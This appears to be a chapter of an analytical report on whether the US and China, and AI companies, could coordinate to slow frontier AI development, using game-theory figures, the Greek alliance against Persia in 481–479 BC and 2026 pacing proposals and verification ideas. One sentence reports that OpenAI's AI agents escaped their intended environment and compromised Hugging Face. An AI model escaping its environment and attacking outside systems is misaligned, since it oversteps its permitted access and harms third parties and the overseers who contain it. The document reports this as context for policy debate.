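In the earlier game between two rulers, the risk threshold for inviting the outsider alone was about 44% if they had to fight to the death, but only about 11% if peace gave each an 80% chance of survival. The United States and China are at peace, so the lower figure fits them better. A government that put the risk of losing control at 10% would race whatever its rival did. At 20%, it would hold back if it was at least 81% sure its rival would too, and at 40%, if it was at least 49% sure.

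Each side's beliefs about the other matter as much as the risk itself. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 40% but thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing puts it at 10% or lower. Washington can then be at most 40% sure that Beijing will hold back, so it races. Beijing may be just as worried and reason the same way about Washington. The side that is behind gains most from a pause, so its warnings may not persuade its rival. The last Jin emperor ran into this problem when he asked the Song for help.

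People close to the decisions disagree widely about the risk. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing "at maximum speed for much longer". The month before, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the company had paused part of its development. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this would take many years of slower progress. On the figures above, a government that agreed with Sacks would race whatever China did, while one that agreed with Lifland would decide mainly on the basis of what it expected China to do.

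Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that none of the companies can risk slowing down alone. That is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. To tell which one the companies are in, we would need to know whether a company would keep racing if it were sure that all the others had stopped.

### The Greek cities and Persia, 481–479 BC

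Rivals have sometimes united against an outsider much stronger than any of them. In 481 BC, as King Xerxes of Persia prepared to invade Greece, the cities that meant to resist him sent delegates to a meeting. According to Herodotus, the main source, who wrote about half a century later, they began by ending their wars with one another. The most serious was between Athens and the nearby island of Aegina. Athens had been building a large fleet for that war, and now put it under a Spartan commander because the other allies refused to follow an Athenian.

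Most Greek cities stayed out of the alliance against Persia. The victors' monument at Delphi listed 31 names, out of several hundred cities. Argos asked for a thirty-year peace with Sparta, its old enemy, and a share of the command, and stayed neutral when Sparta offered less. Gelon, the ruler of Syracuse, promised a large army and fleet if he could lead, but the envoys turned him down.

Other Greeks fought for Persia. The most powerful family in Thessaly had invited Xerxes, and the rest of the Thessalians joined him after the allies gave up the pass that protected them. Thebes, a long-standing enemy of Athens, also joined him. Herodotus thought the Phocians, who lived between Thessaly and Thebes, resisted Persia only because they hated the Thessalians, and would have joined Persia if the Thessalians had resisted. Athens itself had sought an alliance with Persia against Sparta some 25 years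 earlier. Its envoys offered earth and water, the tokens of submission, and the Athenians blamed them for it when they came home.

The alliance nearly broke up before it won. The Persians burned Athens in 480 BC, and the Greek fleet then defeated the Persian fleet at Salamis. That winter the Persian commander Mardonius offered the Athenians their own land back, more territory and self-government if they changed sides. They refused. He invaded again the next summer, and the Spartans, protected by a wall across the Isthmus of Corinth, were slow to send their army. Athenian envoys threatened to make terms with Persia. A man from Tegea, one of Sparta's allies, pointed out that the wall would be useless if the Athenian fleet joined the Persians. The Spartans marched, and the allies destroyed Mardonius's army at Plataea.

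The Greeks had some advantages over two governments trying to slow down AI. Persian heralds had gone round the cities demanding submission, so the Greeks knew what Xerxes wanted, while a misaligned AI would probably give no such notice. Each ally could count the ships and soldiers the others brought, but a government can't easily see what its rival's computers are doing. The allies also swore to punish any Greek city that joined Persia without being forced to, and after Plataea they besieged Thebes until it handed over the leaders who had sided with Persia.

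Their unity did not last. Sparta and Athens were at war within twenty years, and Sparta won their final war in 404 BC with a fleet paid for with Persian money. In 386 BC Persia got back the Greek cities of Asia Minor under a peace that Sparta supported.

### Offers of restraint in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*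 that they wanted to be able to slow down later and did not call for an immediate change of pace.

The US government had already shown it could hold back its own companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. These restrictions were binding, but they applied to finished models, and no rival country had agreed to anything in return.

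On 12 September Amodei called for slower development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed the idea by the end of the day. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. At the start of December, VandeHei and Allen found that no new laws and no real enforcement had followed.

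Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed a law requiring companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a training run or release that it judged too dangerous. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The wait is meant to prevent AI systems from building better AI systems faster than people can follow.

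Anthropic adopted parts of this plan without waiting for a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model from November to January, and will delay it further if the company's security is not good enough by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which gave staff time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build its successors.

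These steps buy little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he and his colleagues think this is slightly too low. One reason is that the company's other research continues. The waiting periods do more:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
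|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up as AI takes over the research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, for every improved model from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a model with very uncertain results. According to The Straits Times, commercial pressure explains the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. A company that holds back alone can delay only as long as it keeps its position, so the 14 days are poor evidence of how long Anthropic would wait if its competitors had to wait too. They are still better evidence than a promise, because the company gives something up by waiting.

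Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about what slowing down is for. He thinks it would take many years to make the risks very small, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a national law can't be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing. A government that secretly meant to race would be less willing to pause its research than to give a speech, so a pause would be better evidence to China that the United States was serious.

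On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show its safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was too far beyond human understanding. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the score misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea.

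Governments have agreed on less than the companies have. During Xi Jinping's visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his essay. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two countries needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

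Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on 30 November for a global agreement that people must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Burnham's office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the reporting of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

| Measure | Binding on | What others can check | What is only stated |
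|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nobody | Who signed | Support for tools to slow down later |
| White House accord, September | Nobody, since it is voluntary | What each company chooses to show | A promise to self-police |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic, by its own choice | Evaluators inside the company could confirm both | That it may lengthen either |
| Amodei's proposed law | Nobody unless Congress passes it | Audits and risk assessments, if it passes | That companies need compulsion |
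| Altman and Brockman's limits | Nobody | Test scores, if companies report them honestly | Willingness to accept limits |
| Trump–Xi talks | No published terms on AI development | Whether each side answers the hotline | Human control and joint guardrails |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Nothing until countries agree the terms | The aims for 2027 |

### A pause that China would have to join

Amodei went further in early December, a week after calling a pause undesirable. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) carried a Reuters report on 7 December that he would accept a pause if China joined it. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the freeze would have to be global and verifiable. Amodei called the chances of this "very low" but said that "we should try", according to International Business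 Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). If he means this, he is in an assurance game, because he would stop if his rival verifiably stopped.

Katzke and Futerman were optimistic in 2024 about checking such an agreement. They expected a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which satellites can easily see, and thought whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into the chips could catch what satellites missed. They also expected the project to be distinct from ordinary AI, with no economy yet depending on its results.

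That last point matters because of a problem the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found in older arms treaties. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its word, but not so much that they expose military secrets. Agreements therefore work best when the army and the economy make little use of the forbidden technology and inspectors can tell it from civilian technology. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, and place their hopes in a treaty limited to superintelligence.

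The distinction is harder to draw in late 2026. Anthropic's Claude writes code for customers, helps with the company's own research and has chosen targets for the US military. A satellite can show that a data centre is running, but not which of these jobs its computers are doing. Inspectors would need to look inside, where they might see things neither government wanted to reveal. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers that train frontier models separate from those the armed forces use. They warn that their plan would be harder to implement if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

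Imperfect inspections could still be enough if both governments thought the danger was great. Under Katzke and Futerman's made-up scores, each side could hold back even if it thought the other was almost 90% likely to cheat. Under their 10% risk of losing control, with no added risk of war, each could hold back only if it thought the chance of cheating was at most 10%.
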